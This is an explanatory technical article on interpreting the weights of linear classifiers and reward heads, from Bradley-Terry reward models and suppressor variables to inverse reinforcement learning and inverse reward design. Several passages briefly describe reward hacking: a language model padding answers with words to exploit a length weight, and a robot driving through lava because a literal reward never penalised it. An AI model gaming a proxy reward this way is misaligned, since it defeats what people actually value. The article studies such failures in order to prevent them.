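# Interpretability of Linear Classifiers and Reward Models: Engineered Features Compared with Learned Representations

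## What does a linear classifier or reward head compute, and what is there to read in it?

A linear model scores an input by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding the results. A feature is a number that a program or a person derives from the input, such as a text's word count, and its weight sets how much and in which direction it moves the score. Statisticians were using linear models to analyse yes-or-no data by the 1960s, particularly in medicine, and language researchers began using them to label texts in the 1990s, according to Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2025). FICO, the American credit-scoring company, also trained linear models and gave interpretability as a reason, according to Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016).

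A linear classifier sorts inputs into classes, such as requests that a chatbot should refuse and requests that it should answer. A linear reward head scores the answers that a language model writes, and developers then train the model towards higher scores. Both use the same formula, a weighted sum of features, so each score splits exactly into one contribution per feature. Whether a person can interpret those contributions depends on what the features stand for, which varies greatly between designs.

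### The score and its parts

The model first turns the input x into a list of numbers, φ(x). The rule that does this is the feature map. Schneider (2023), in *Linear Models for Classification*, takes the task of deciding whether the word "interest" has its financial sense in a given sentence. For a headline about Wall Street veterans and interest rates, φ(x) holds a 1 for "the next word is *rates*", a 1 for "contains *Wall Street*", a 0 for "the previous word is *best*", and so on down the list. The model multiplies each entry by its weight, adds the products, and adds a constant b, the bias or intercept:

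score(x) = w·φ(x) + b = w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + … + wₙφₙ(x) + b

Each product wⱼφⱼ(x) is feature j's contribution to the score for x. In Schneider's example, the next word "rates" contributes +5, the phrase "Wall Street" contributes +4, and the constant contributes −3. Smaller contributions bring the total to 6.59, well on the financial side of zero. A sentence about a pet's best interest scores −6.74.

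A score can be any number, so a classifier that has to give a probability passes it through the logistic function:

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

A score of 0 becomes a probability of 50%, a score of 2 becomes 88%, and a score of −2 becomes 12%. The score is the logarithm of the odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), so contributions add up in log-odds, not in percentages. A contribution of +1 always multiplies the odds by about 2.7, which raises a probability of 50% to 73% but one of 95% only to 98%.

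### What a reward model is for

Developers have no formula for scoring answers, so they train a reward model on human comparisons. People look at two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and the reward model learns to give higher scores to the answers they picked. Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) then pushes the language model towards answers that score well. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the reward model as a proxy objective. The language model can inherit the proxy's faults, since training favours whatever scores highly, and this is a good reason to try to interpret the reward model.

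The usual bridge from scores to choices is a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952, and that is equivalent, up to a change of scale, to the Elo ratings of chess players. It puts the difference of two rewards through the logistic function:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

A toy reward has three features: the number of factual errors in an answer, its length in hundreds of words, and whether it refuses the request (1 if so, 0 if not). The weights are −1.5, +0.2 and −1.0, and the constant is 0. Answer A has no errors and 300 words, answer B has one error and 500 words, and neither refuses the request.

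| Feature | Weight | Contribution in A | Contribution in B | Share of the gap (A minus B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual errors | −1.5 | 0 | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Length | +0.2 | +0.6 | +1.0 | −0.4 |
| Refusal | −1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Score** | | **0.6** | **−0.5** | **+1.1** |

Since σ(1.1) is 0.75, the model gives A a 75% chance of being the preferred answer. The last column accounts for the whole gap. B's error lowers its score by 1.5, and its extra two hundred words raise it by 0.4. The weights also show, before any answer is scored, that 750 extra words make up for one factual error. Someone who finds that trade-off absurd can change the weights.

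The constant b cancels in the subtraction. Oakland University's *Reward Model Training Demo*, a teaching page that trains a linear head on synthetic preference pairs, notes that adding the same amount to every reward would not change any preference probability. Features with the same value in both answers also cancel, including any that describe only the prompt. A's score of 0.6 therefore does not show on its own whether A is a good answer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a reward model as a proxy fitted to comparisons, not an absolute measuring device.

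### Where the weights come from

A person could set the three weights by hand, but more often training finds them by minimizing the loss −ln σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) over many pairs. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes this as logistic regression on reward differences, so most of what applies to reading a classifier's weights also applies to a reward head's.

Suppose that a person preferred A in the toy example. One training step moves the weights along the difference φ(A) − φ(B), which is (−1, −2, 0), scaled by one minus the predicted probability, here 0.25, and by a step size. The penalty on errors grows slightly, and the weight on length falls by twice as much, even if the person never thought about length. This is a weakness of training on labels that record the choice but not the reason for it. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) treats it as a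 causal ambiguity in each comparison, which the model has to compensate for by pooling patterns from many similar pairs.

Pooling works when length and errors vary separately across the data. When longer answers also tend to be more informative, length can get a positive weight that actually reflects informativeness. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists this length bias among the known limits of Bradley-Terry reward models, along with their inability to record ties and their reduction of safety, helpfulness and every other quality to one number. A linear head over named features also produces one number, but it shows each quality separately before adding them up.

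The labels also have faults, so even perfectly readable weights may record labellers' mistakes. Labellers work under instructions and time pressure, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that they may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong.

Training can also fit the data too closely. If a word happens to occur only in positive examples, its weight grows very large, even if the word is irrelevant to the label. Developers counter this with regularisation, which adds a penalty on large weights to the loss. L2 regularisation (ridge) penalises the sum of the squared weights and leaves many small weights. L1 regularisation (lasso) penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values and sets many of them to exactly zero, which leaves fewer for a person to read.

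Accuracy is a poor measure of a classifier when one class is rare. Jurafsky and Martin imagine a million tweets, of which 100 are about a pie company. A classifier that labels every tweet "not about pie" is 99.99% accurate but finds none of the tweets the company wants. Researchers often report the AUC instead, which is the probability that the classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and chance gives 0.5. The pie classifier also gets 0.5 because it gives every tweet the same score. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can be computed without choosing a cut-off.

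### The same last step over different features

Few reward models in use resemble the toy, yet most of them finish with the same formula. Large language models are transformers, networks that process a text as tokens (words or pieces of words) in a series of layers. At each layer and token the network holds a vector of numbers, its activations, often a thousand of them or more. To build a reward model, developers take a trained language model, remove the part that predicts the next word, and attach a linear head that maps the last token's activations h to a single number:

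r = w·h + b

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes this design as typical and notes that it has the same structure as classification with BERT, an earlier text network. For example, *CRISP* (2026), a project on cultural propriety, added a randomly initialised linear head to each of two Qwen3 language models, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, and trained head and network together.

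In the notation above, the only change is that h replaces φ(x). A lecture on text classification at UMass Amherst (2025) gives a smaller example, in which students can replace word counts with averaged word embeddings (learned vectors that represent words) and keep the same logistic regression, because "it's just a different type of feature vector". The embeddings typically perform better on short texts.

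Designs thus differ in where the features come from, and they form a range:

| Features | What fixes their meaning | One feature might be |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-coded | A person, in code | The count of words from a list of negative words |
| Graded criteria | A person, in a written definition that a person or a language model applies | "Does the answer address the question?", scored 0 to 10 |
| Concept bottleneck | A person names the concept and a network learns to predict it | "Complains about slow service", for a restaurant review |
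| Sparse autoencoder latents (entries of a large learned dictionary, of which a few at a time rebuild the activations) | Training, with a name that someone has to find afterwards | An entry that is active mostly on apologies |
| Raw activations | Training, usually with no name at all | The 700th number in the vector |

Jurafsky and Martin score a film review with six hand-coded features, among them counts of positive and negative words from fixed lists and the logarithm of the review's length. Their model gives the review a 70% chance of being positive. Positive words contribute +7.5 to the score, negative words −10, and length +2.9. The positive result depends on length, because without that term the score would fall below zero and the review would count as negative. A reader can compute the contribution of the 700th entry of an activation vector just as exactly, but doesn't know what that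 entry represents. Researchers call a linear classifier on activations a probe, and they start without knowing what its individual inputs represent.

Jurafsky and Martin say that the field turned from hand-coded features to learned ones because designing features by hand takes a great deal of work. The choice of features also affects how easily a person can understand the model. The MIT lecture notes *Interpretability in Data-Centric ML* compare two models of Californian house prices that perform about equally well, one using the dataset's basic features and the other using automatically generated ones. The notes present the explanation of the first as much easier to reason about. They also show a decision tree, a type of model usually considered clear, built on features from a principal component analysis. Because the analysis mixes the original variables together, a person can follow every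 branch and still learn nothing about houses. Normalising even a familiar variable can make it harder to interpret, since an income of $50,000 means more to most people than a normalised income of 0.67.

### What it means to understand a linear model

Lipton distinguished three things people mean when they call a model transparent. Simulatability applies to the whole model and means that a person can take the input and the weights and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. Decomposability applies to the parts and means that each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Algorithmic transparency applies to training. For a linear model, researchers understand the shape of the error surface and can prove that training converges to a unique solution, but deep networks have no such guarantee.

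Researchers still sort models this way, for instance in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026). *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) measured simulatability by asking people multiple-choice questions about a formula's output, and decomposability by asking them how the formula behaves when one variable changes. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) nests the terms, so that a simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. That nesting seems doubtful if simulating a model only means doing its arithmetic, because a person can add three products whose inputs are named X1, X2 and X3 without knowing what any of them measures.

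Lipton doubted early on that linear models deserve their reputation for interpretability. In *The Myth of Model Interpretability*, an article for the data-science site KDnuggets, he considered a linear model that diagnoses diabetes. Naming the largest contributions describes such a model fairly if it has a handful of features, but would misdescribe it if the evidence were spread thinly across a million, even if everything named were true. In his 2016 paper he goes further, arguing that a sufficiently high-dimensional linear model can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

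Lipton also objects to what he calls heavily engineered features, meaning inputs so transformed by preprocessing that nobody can say what a value stands for. This is close to the opposite of an engineered feature in the sense of one whose meaning a person fixed in advance. He argues that linear models often need such processing to match the accuracy of neural networks, and that it makes them less decomposable. Neural networks tend to start from raw inputs that mean something to people, so we may have to choose between a simple model and understandable inputs.

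The last step of a reward head on activations is linear, like the toy model's, but it sums a thousand terms or more, too many for a person to simulate in practice. Its inputs also have no names, which rules out decomposition. The proof about training covers the head only if developers hold the rest of the network fixed, and *CRISP* trained the two together, as is common.

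## When do the weights show what each feature contributes?

Clear feature names make a linear model easier to read, but people can still misread its weights. A feature's contribution exactly describes the model's arithmetic, while people usually want to learn how the feature relates to the label. They take a large weight to mean that the feature is strongly related to the label, and a negative weight to mean that the feature makes the label less likely. Either conclusion can be wrong, even if the model predicts well and every feature measures what its name suggests.

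### Units and coding

The size of a weight depends on the feature's unit. A reward head that adds 0.2 points for every hundred words has a weight of 0.2 if length is measured in hundreds of words, 0.002 if it is measured in single words, and 2 if it is measured in thousands. The scores are the same in all three cases, so a feature's rank by weight depends partly on its unit.

Developers deal with this by standardising each feature, which means subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of its typical spread. Each weight then gives the change in score for a typical change in the feature. In the toy reward described earlier, one factual error counted 7.5 times as much as a hundred words. If the standard deviations are 150 words and half an error, the standardised weights are 0.3 for length and −0.75 for errors, so the weight on errors is only 2.5 times as large.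 Standardising also makes regularisation fairer, because a penalty on large weights otherwise falls hardest on features measured in large units.

Standardised weights depend on how much each feature varies in the dataset. If all the training answers had about the same length, length would look unimportant, yet the head would still add 0.2 for every extra hundred words. A language model trained against this head could write far longer answers than any in the dataset, so developers should also look at the weight in its original unit.

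A feature's values may also mean something that its name doesn't suggest. Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), trained models on the records of pneumonia patients, 91% of whom had a recorded heart rate of 0. The zero meant that nobody had measured the heart rate, or that staff had assumed it was normal. A single weight on this feature would treat the zeros as the lowest heart rates in the data. The records also used 0 for a missing blood urea nitrogen test, and the model learned that patients without a result had a lower risk of dying, probably because doctors tend not to order the test for people who look healthy. A separate yes-or-no feature for "not measured" would let a linear model give missing values their own weight.

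### Correlated features

Suppose a reward head uses both the word count and the sentence count of an answer. If the two counts were always equal, the score would depend only on the sum of their weights. Weights of 0.2 and 0, 0.1 and 0.1, or 5 and −4.8 would all give the same scores, so no amount of data could distinguish them. Statisticians call this problem collinearity.

When one feature is nearly a copy of another, the data favour one pair of weights, but only weakly. In least-squares regression with two features whose correlation is ρ, the variance of each estimated weight is 1/(1 − ρ²) times what it would be if the features were uncorrelated, or about ten times at a correlation of 0.95. A slightly different sample could then turn a positive weight negative while the predictions barely change.

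More flexible models have the same problem. A generalised additive model replaces each weighted feature with a curve, so risk could rise with age up to 80 and then level off. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (Zhang, Martinelli and John, 2025) describes several ways different curves can produce the same predictions, and argues for restraint in calling such models interpretable.

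Regularisation picks one solution, but for reasons that have little to do with what the features mean. The L2 penalty is smallest when exact copies share the weight equally, so each of two copies looks half as important as length is to the model. The L1 penalty is the same for weights of 0.2 and 0 as for 0.1 and 0.1. Chance differences in the sample therefore determine which near-copy gets more weight, and L1 often keeps one and sets the other to zero. A zero for sentence count is only weak evidence that it doesn't matter, because another sample might have kept sentence count and dropped word count.

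One way to find unstable weights is to refit the model on resampled data. A bootstrap does this many times, each time drawing examples at random from the dataset, with replacement, until the new dataset is as large as the original. If the larger of two weights keeps changing from one refit to the next, their separate values are not reliable guides to what each feature contributes. Caruana and colleagues trained on 100 resampled datasets and used the variation between the resulting models to draw error bars around each curve. *Common and distinct neurofunctional signatures of dynamic naturalistic emotion regulation strategies*, a brain-imaging study, used 10,000 resamples to find which weights differed reliably from zero.

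Grouping correlated features and reporting their total contribution also helps. The total for "length" can be stable even when the split between word count and sentence count is not. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018), in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, tested grouping on recordings from 38 electrodes in the brain of a resting epilepsy patient. They added an artificial signal to half of the conditions, so they knew where it was, and trained linear classifiers on about a thousand time points per electrode. They then scored how well the weights matched the true signal, with 1 as a perfect match. The average score was 0.66 for single time points and 0.84 after they combined the weights for each electrode. A second classifier, which already grouped the features by electrode during training, improved from 0.58 to 0.72.

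Grouping features does not show which feature in the group matters. Finding out requires data in which those features vary separately. Developers of reward models are well placed to collect such data because they can write pairs of answers with the same number of words but different numbers of sentences, and ask people which answer they prefer.

### Omitted variables and the asthma case

A model can also lack a variable that matters. Any included feature that correlates with the missing one then takes over part of its effect. In least-squares regression with one included feature and one missing variable, the fitted weight is:

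fitted weight = the feature's own effect + (the missing variable's effect × how much the missing variable rises per unit of the feature)

Suppose people like an answer 0.1 points less for every extra hundred words and 0.1 points more for every useful fact. Suppose also that an extra hundred words usually adds three facts. A model without a feature for facts gives length a weight of −0.1 + 0.1 × 3 = +0.2 per hundred words. This weight predicts people's choices well while longer answers contain more facts. It becomes harmful when a language model learns to add words without facts, because the reward head then gives higher scores to answers that people like less.

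The best-known real case comes from a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. As Caruana and colleagues recount, neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression on one of the datasets. Another method in the project learned readable rules, one of which predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which was so effective that they died less often than other patients. A model that used this pattern to decide whom to send home would have denied asthma patients the care that lowered their risk.

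Logistic regression had learned the same thing, but the researchers could see the negative weight on asthma and change it to zero or a positive number. They could also have repaired the neural network, for example by retraining it without asthma patients, but they rejected it because they couldn't tell what else it had learned. Pregnant women might also get more intensive care, for instance, so the network could have learned to predict a lower risk for them.

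Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, which had 14,199 patients and 46 features, such as age, blood tests and chest X-ray findings. About 11% of the patients had died. The researchers trained on 9,847 patients and tested on the other 4,352. Logistic regression reached an AUC of 0.843, a random forest (which combines many decision trees) 0.846, and a generalised additive model 0.854. Adding ten terms for pairs of features raised the additive model's AUC to 0.858. In this model, the most accurate of the four, asthma also lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected that those patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care.

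These AUCs could not have revealed the problem, because the test patients had received the same kind of care as the training patients. In slides for a talk, Caruana (2022) says the unrepaired model is good for health insurers but needs repair before anyone uses it for treatment decisions. This makes sense because an insurer wants to know how many patients will die under the usual care, while a doctor wants to know what would happen without it.

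If people know the direction of an effect in advance, they can impose a sign constraint, such as one that stops training from giving asthma a negative weight. A related constraint, monotonicity, stops a curve from changing direction, and Caruana uses it to correct what the model learned about patients over 100. These constraints only prevent mistakes that someone already suspects. They also don't add the missing variable, so a model forced to give asthma zero weight may shift some of the effect to correlated features such as wheezing or chronic lung disease. Recording the treatment would address the cause, but a hospital can't use it to decide on admission because the treatment comes afterwards. Randomising care would separate the effect of asthma from the effect of treatment, but is usually unethical.

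### Suppressor variables

In the asthma case the feature at least went along with the outcome. A feature can also get a large weight although it has no relation to the label at all. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, show this with two features:

x₁ = s + d
x₂ = d

Here s is the signal that the model should recover and d is an independent disturbance. In a brain recording, s might be the response to a picture and d the patient's heartbeat. Both have mean 0 and variance 1. A model that uses x₁ alone can explain only half of the variance in s. A model that uses both features can subtract the disturbance. Since x₁ − x₂ = s, the best weights are (1, −1), and they predict s perfectly. The two weights are equally large, even though x₂ alone carries no information about s.

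Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable because the model uses it to suppress noise in another feature. x₂ becomes informative about s once x₁ is known. If x₁ is 3, then s and d add up to 3, and learning that d is 2 shows that s is 1. In causal terms, x₁ is a collider, a variable with two separate causes. *cc-Shapley* (2026) explains suppressors by the link that appears between two causes when a model accounts for their common effect.

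Suppressors can also occur outside brain research. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) describes a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Because normal blood pressure rises with age, a model may need a weight on age to determine whether a reading is high for the patient's age. A doctor could mistake that weight for evidence that age affects the disease. In a reward head, a count of flagged errors may rise with length because a longer text gives the checker more to flag. Length could then get a positive weight to correct the count, even if people don't care about length.

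Haufe and colleagues propose a correction that multiplies the weights by the covariance matrix of the features. This matrix holds each feature's variance and the covariance of each pair. In the example, x₁ has variance 2, x₂ has variance 1, and their covariance is 1:

first entry: 2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 1
second entry: 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0

The result, (1, 0), is called the activation pattern, and it places the signal in x₁ only. For a linear model with several outputs, the general formula is:

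A = Σₓ W Σŝ⁻¹

W is the weight matrix, with one column per output, and Σₓ and Σŝ are the covariance matrices of the features and the model's outputs. With a single output, each entry of the pattern is the covariance between a feature and the score, divided by the variance of the score. The derivation assumes that the features are centred on zero, that no output is a linear combination of the others, and that the part of the features the outputs don't explain is uncorrelated with the outputs. Under these conditions the pattern is unique. The pattern is proportional to the weights when the features are uncorrelated and have equal variances, which is rare in practice.

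The pattern describes the signal the model extracted, which may differ from the one its developers wanted. If some of the disturbance remains in the model's score, features that carry only the disturbance will also appear in the pattern. Haufe and colleagues therefore advise checking a model's accuracy before interpreting its pattern.

They also tested the correction on 100 simulated datasets with 64 features, in which a disturbance was much stronger than the signal. The weights of an unregularised logistic regression correlated only 0.44 with the true location of the signal. L1 regularisation raised this to 0.65 and L2 to 0.76, while the patterns reached 0.96 or more. The misleading weights were also stable across datasets, so resampling does not protect against suppressors, because the model's accuracy depends on their weights in every sample.

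#### Tests of explanation methods

Many tools that researchers use to explain complex models have the same weakness. In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021) generated 100 datasets, each with a thousand images of 8 by 8 pixels. The signal that separated the two classes was in the upper-left and lower-left corners, and a disturbance unrelated to the classes was in the upper-left and upper-right corners. Linear classifiers separated the classes almost perfectly when the signal was strongest. The researchers then used AUC to measure how well each explanation method ranked the pixels with signal above the others.

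Two popular methods, LIME and permutation importance, levelled off at around 0.6, not far above chance. LIME fits a small linear model to the original model's behaviour near a single input, while permutation importance shuffles a feature's values and records how much accuracy drops. SHAP, which divides a score among the features by averaging over the orders in which they could enter the model, did moderately well. The activation pattern came close to a perfect score.

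*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) then worked out the reason in a model with two features. Only the first depends on the class, and the second is the suppressor. Both contain noise, with standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c. The best weights are proportional to (1, −c·s₁/s₂), so the suppressor's weight grows in magnitude as s₂ shrinks and can be more than twice that of the informative feature. LIME approximately reproduces these weights. The common version of SHAP returns each weight times the feature's value, which can already be read from the linear model. Both methods credit the suppressor whenever the noise is correlated. The methods that gave it zero all used the correlations in the data as well as the model.

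*Correcting misinterpretations of additive models* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2025) reports that additive models have the same problem and extends the activation pattern to them. The asthma effect was found with this kind of model, so readable curves need the same caution as readable weights.

It is less certain how often suppressors cause trouble in practice. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda objected that Haufe and colleagues' examples had unusually weak signals. In their electrode data, which came from a single patient, features without signal got misleading weights mainly when the signal was weak, and rarely ranked among the top ten electrodes. This fits the formula above, where the suppressor's weight shrinks as the noise in the informative feature shrinks. But they concede that it is hard to know which situation a real dataset is in.

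#### What the correction leaves out

Wilming and colleagues count a feature as important only if it has a statistical association with the label. That definition suits a scientist who wants to know where a signal is, but it can miss features that matter only in combination. *cc-Shapley* gives an example of two features that are important together but have no importance alone. The definition also leaves out how a model uses a feature. In the two-feature example, raising x₂ by 1 while x₁ stays the same lowers the score by 1, although the pattern's value for x₂ is zero. For a model fitted by least squares, the pattern is proportional to the covariance between each feature and the label, which anyone could compute without a model.

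Developers of reward models need both the pattern and the weights. The pattern helps them check whether the head measures something people value. The weights show what a language model could gain by changing one feature alone, and training tends to produce such changes. If length has a positive weight only to correct an error count, padding an answer with error-free sentences still raises its score.

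### Which reward weights comparisons can identify

The constant and any feature that describes only the prompt add the same amount to both answers' scores, so they cancel out of a comparison, and training a reward head on comparisons can't determine their weights. The weight of a prompt feature stays at its starting value unless regularisation shrinks it. So a weight of zero on "the prompt is about medicine" isn't evidence that people rate medical answers like any others, and a weight of 0.3 may be left over from random initialisation.

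Combinations of features can also cancel. Suppose a head has three yes-or-no features, for refusals, partial answers and full answers, and exactly one applies to each response. Adding 5 to all three weights raises every score by 5 and changes no comparison. Developers can learn from the data that a full answer is worth 1.2 points more than a refusal, but not what either is worth alone. They can fix the weight for refusals at zero and read the other two relative to it. Comparisons can identify all the weights only if every weighted combination of the features differs between the two answers in some pairs.

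A prompt feature can still matter when it is combined with a feature of the answer. For example, "refuses a dangerous request" may be true of one answer and false of the other, so the head can learn its weight from comparisons. If the head has only a general feature for refusals, that feature's weight will reflect both justified and needless refusals, in proportion to how often each occurs in the training pairs.

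The remedies for misread weights also have to use differences between answers to the same prompt. Length may vary enormously between answers to prompts that ask for a date and prompts that ask for an essay, but little between two answers to the same prompt, and standardising should use the variation within pairs. Features can also be collinear within pairs without being collinear across all answers. If one of two language models writes longer answers with more bullet points, it is hard to separate the effect of length from that of bullet points in a dataset that always compares the two models. The covariance correction also needs the covariance matrix of the differences.

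Comparing two answers to the same prompt removes some disturbances. If an automatic grader gives higher scores on easy prompts, it raises the scores of both answers equally, and the head needs no suppressor to correct for it. If the grader gives higher scores to confident answers, the disturbance can remain, because one answer in a pair may be more confident than the other.

Even the overall size of the weights is weak evidence of what people value. If labellers often disagree, training makes all the weights smaller, since no feature predicts the choice reliably. If the head can rank every training pair correctly, larger weights always reduce the loss, so their size depends on the regularisation or on when training stops. Ratios between weights, such as the number of extra words that make up for one error, are usually a safer basis for comparing two heads. To learn whether an answer is good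 enough to show a user, developers need another kind of label, such as a person's judgement of that answer alone.

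## How does a reward built from hand-coded features work, and what happens when a feature is missing?

Roboticists were learning linear rewards from people years before language models had reward models. Their features describe the state of the world, such as which lane a car is in, and a person writes the code that computes each one. An agent moves from state to state by taking actions, and its policy is the rule by which it picks them. The reward for being in state s is a weighted sum, usually without a constant:

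R(s) = w·φ(s)

Listing a reward's features is often easier than choosing their weights. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) use the example of highway driving, in which drivers trade off speed, following distance, lane changes and the safety of pedestrians. Although both could drive, they did not believe they could specify the right weights for driving well. Engineers often adjust such weights by hand until the behaviour looks right.

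Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers the reward from behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, identified the main difficulty, which is that many different rewards fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, since it makes every policy equally good. They suggested choosing a reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by as much as possible. When there were too many states to give each its own reward, they represented the reward as a weighted sum of features. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, they did the same when only a sample of someone's behaviour was available, which is the more common situation.

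### Why feature totals are enough

Abbeel and Ng avoided this difficulty by seeking only a policy that earns about as much reward as the expert's, even if they never recovered the expert's reward function.

The value of a policy π is the total reward it can expect, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ slightly below 1 for each step:

value(π) = E[R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …]
= E[w·φ(s₀) + γ w·φ(s₁) + γ² w·φ(s₂) + …]
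= w·E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …]
= w·μ(π)

The weights can move outside the expectation because they are the same at every step. This leaves μ(π), a list of the expected total for each feature. If γ is 0.9, a car that always stays in the right lane has a total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 for the feature "in the right lane". Two policies with the same totals have the same value, even if they behave differently in other ways.

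Suppose an imitator's totals differ from the expert's by 0.03 on one feature and 0.04 on another. The distance between the two lists is then 0.05. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the difference in value is at most the length of the weight vector times this distance:

|w·μ(π) − w·μ(expert)| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖μ(π) − μ(expert)‖

Abbeel and Ng assume that the weights' absolute values add up to at most 1, so the vector's length is also at most 1. The imitator therefore comes within 0.05 of the expert's value whatever the true weights are. Their algorithm looks for such an imitator:

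1. Start with a random policy and estimate its feature totals.
2. Find the weights, with a length of at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin.
3. Stop if this margin is below a chosen tolerance.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for these weights.
5. Estimate the new policy's totals and add it to the list.
6. Return to step 2.

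When the algorithm stops, no weights exist under which the expert beats every policy on the list by more than the tolerance. A designer can then test the policies and choose one, or the agent can pick one at random at the start of each run, with probabilities that bring its average feature totals as close as possible to the expert's. Abbeel and Ng prove that the number of rounds grows only slightly faster than the number of features.

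"Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning" tested its algorithm in a driving simulator with 15 features, five for the car's position across the road and ten for its distance from the nearest car in its lane. One author demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each, and the algorithm imitated all five. For a careful style, it used a weight of −0.077 on collisions and +0.032 on the right lane. Two other styles involved collisions about 6% of the time. In one, the driver returned to the road to hit cars, and collisions got a weight of +0.108. In the other, the driver stayed in the middle lane and ignored the traffic, and collisions got only +0.009, against +0.813 for the middle lane. In this case, the weights reflected a difference in aims that the collision rate alone would not have shown.

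But the proof covers only the policy, not the weights. Step 2 picks the weights that make the current imitators score worst compared with the expert, and these may differ from the expert's weights. Abbeel and Ng say only that the weight values in their experiment generally make intuitive sense.

### Learning the weights from choices

Demonstrations are hard to give for some tasks, such as moving a robot arm with many joints. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017), Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues instead showed people two trajectories, such as two ways for a car to move through traffic, and asked which they preferred. A blog post by Stanford's ILIAD robotics laboratory, *Batch-Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018), explains the method. The features of a driving trajectory might be its alignment with the road and lane, its speed, and its distance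 from the closest car. The Bradley-Terry model gives the probability of each choice.

The robot keeps a probability distribution over possible weights and updates it after each answer. Suppose it considers two weightings of speed and distance equally likely, (2, 1) and (1, 2). Trajectory A is one unit faster than B but passes one unit closer to another car. Under the first weighting, A scores 1 higher than B, and the person has a 73% chance of choosing it. Under the second, A scores 1 lower, and the chance is 27%. If the person chooses B, the probability of the second weighting rises from 50% to 73%. If A had been one unit better on both features, both weightings would have given the same probability of choosing A, so the answer would not have changed the robot's distribution.

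Sadigh and colleagues therefore had the system generate its own questions. It searches for a pair of trajectories to compare so that either answer would rule out as many of the remaining weights as possible. In a driving simulation, this converged faster than methods that did not select their questions, but it took 79 seconds per question on the driving task in Stanford ILIAD's tests. Generating questions in batches of ten reduced this to between 5 and 6 seconds per question.

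The most informative questions about people's preferences can involve strange choices. Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, show an example in which people choose between a car that repeatedly crashes into another and one that leaves the road and drives backwards. They wanted to learn how people actually like to drive, so they instead used trajectories that were each optimal for some plausible weighting of the features.

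### Readable weights and missing features

These methods all find weights for features that someone has already listed. A person can read every weight and see how the reward trades off those features, but the reward is still incomplete if the list leaves out something people care about.

Katz and colleagues measured what one list had missed. Their four hand-coded features covered staying in lane, keeping speed, heading and avoiding collisions. The speed feature was −(v − 1)², which is highest when the car drives at speed 1. The collision feature was

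−exp(−(7Δx² + 3Δy²))

where Δx and Δy are the distances between the cars across and along the road. It is −1 when the cars are in the same place and close to 0 when they are far apart. The constants 7 and 3 suit the shape of the car, and nobody could guess them from the name "collision avoidance".

Fifteen licensed drivers each answered 100 questions for training and 75 for testing. The researchers then added a fifth feature, computed by a small neural network trained on each driver's answers. It improved prediction accuracy by 2% to 21% for 14 of the 15 drivers. The exception was the driver whose choices the four hand-coded features already predicted best. For some drivers, then, the hand-coded features had left out a good deal. The fifth feature had no name, so the researchers had to plot it against one input at a time to find out what it measured. For one driver, it peaked when the car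 pointed straight down the road, something one of the hand-coded features already covered.

A short feature list can also reduce the number of demonstrations an algorithm needs. In a second experiment, Abbeel and Ng used a grid of 64 regions with one feature each, where only a few regions had any reward. Their algorithm needed fewer demonstrations when they specified which regions those were. In real tasks, nobody can reliably specify which features affect the reward, so a designer who shortens the list may remove one that does.

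Abbeel and Ng considered rewards that their features could not fully express. They show that the extra loss is at most proportional to the largest size of the missing part. The extra loss is therefore small if the missing part is always small, such as a mild dislike of changing lanes. But none of their 15 features recorded pedestrians. If the missing part is a huge penalty for hitting one, the bound allows a large loss even when the imitator matches all 15 totals exactly.

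### Inverse reward design

A feature can also be missing because the situation it describes never came up while the designer was choosing the reward. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) studies this in a simulated world called Lavaland. A designer wants a robot to cross a grid to a target quickly and keep off the grass. Her training map is 70% dirt and 30% grass, and she picks a reward that works well there. The robot then has to cross a map that is 5% lava. A robot that takes the reward literally may drive through the lava, because the designer never thought to penalise it.

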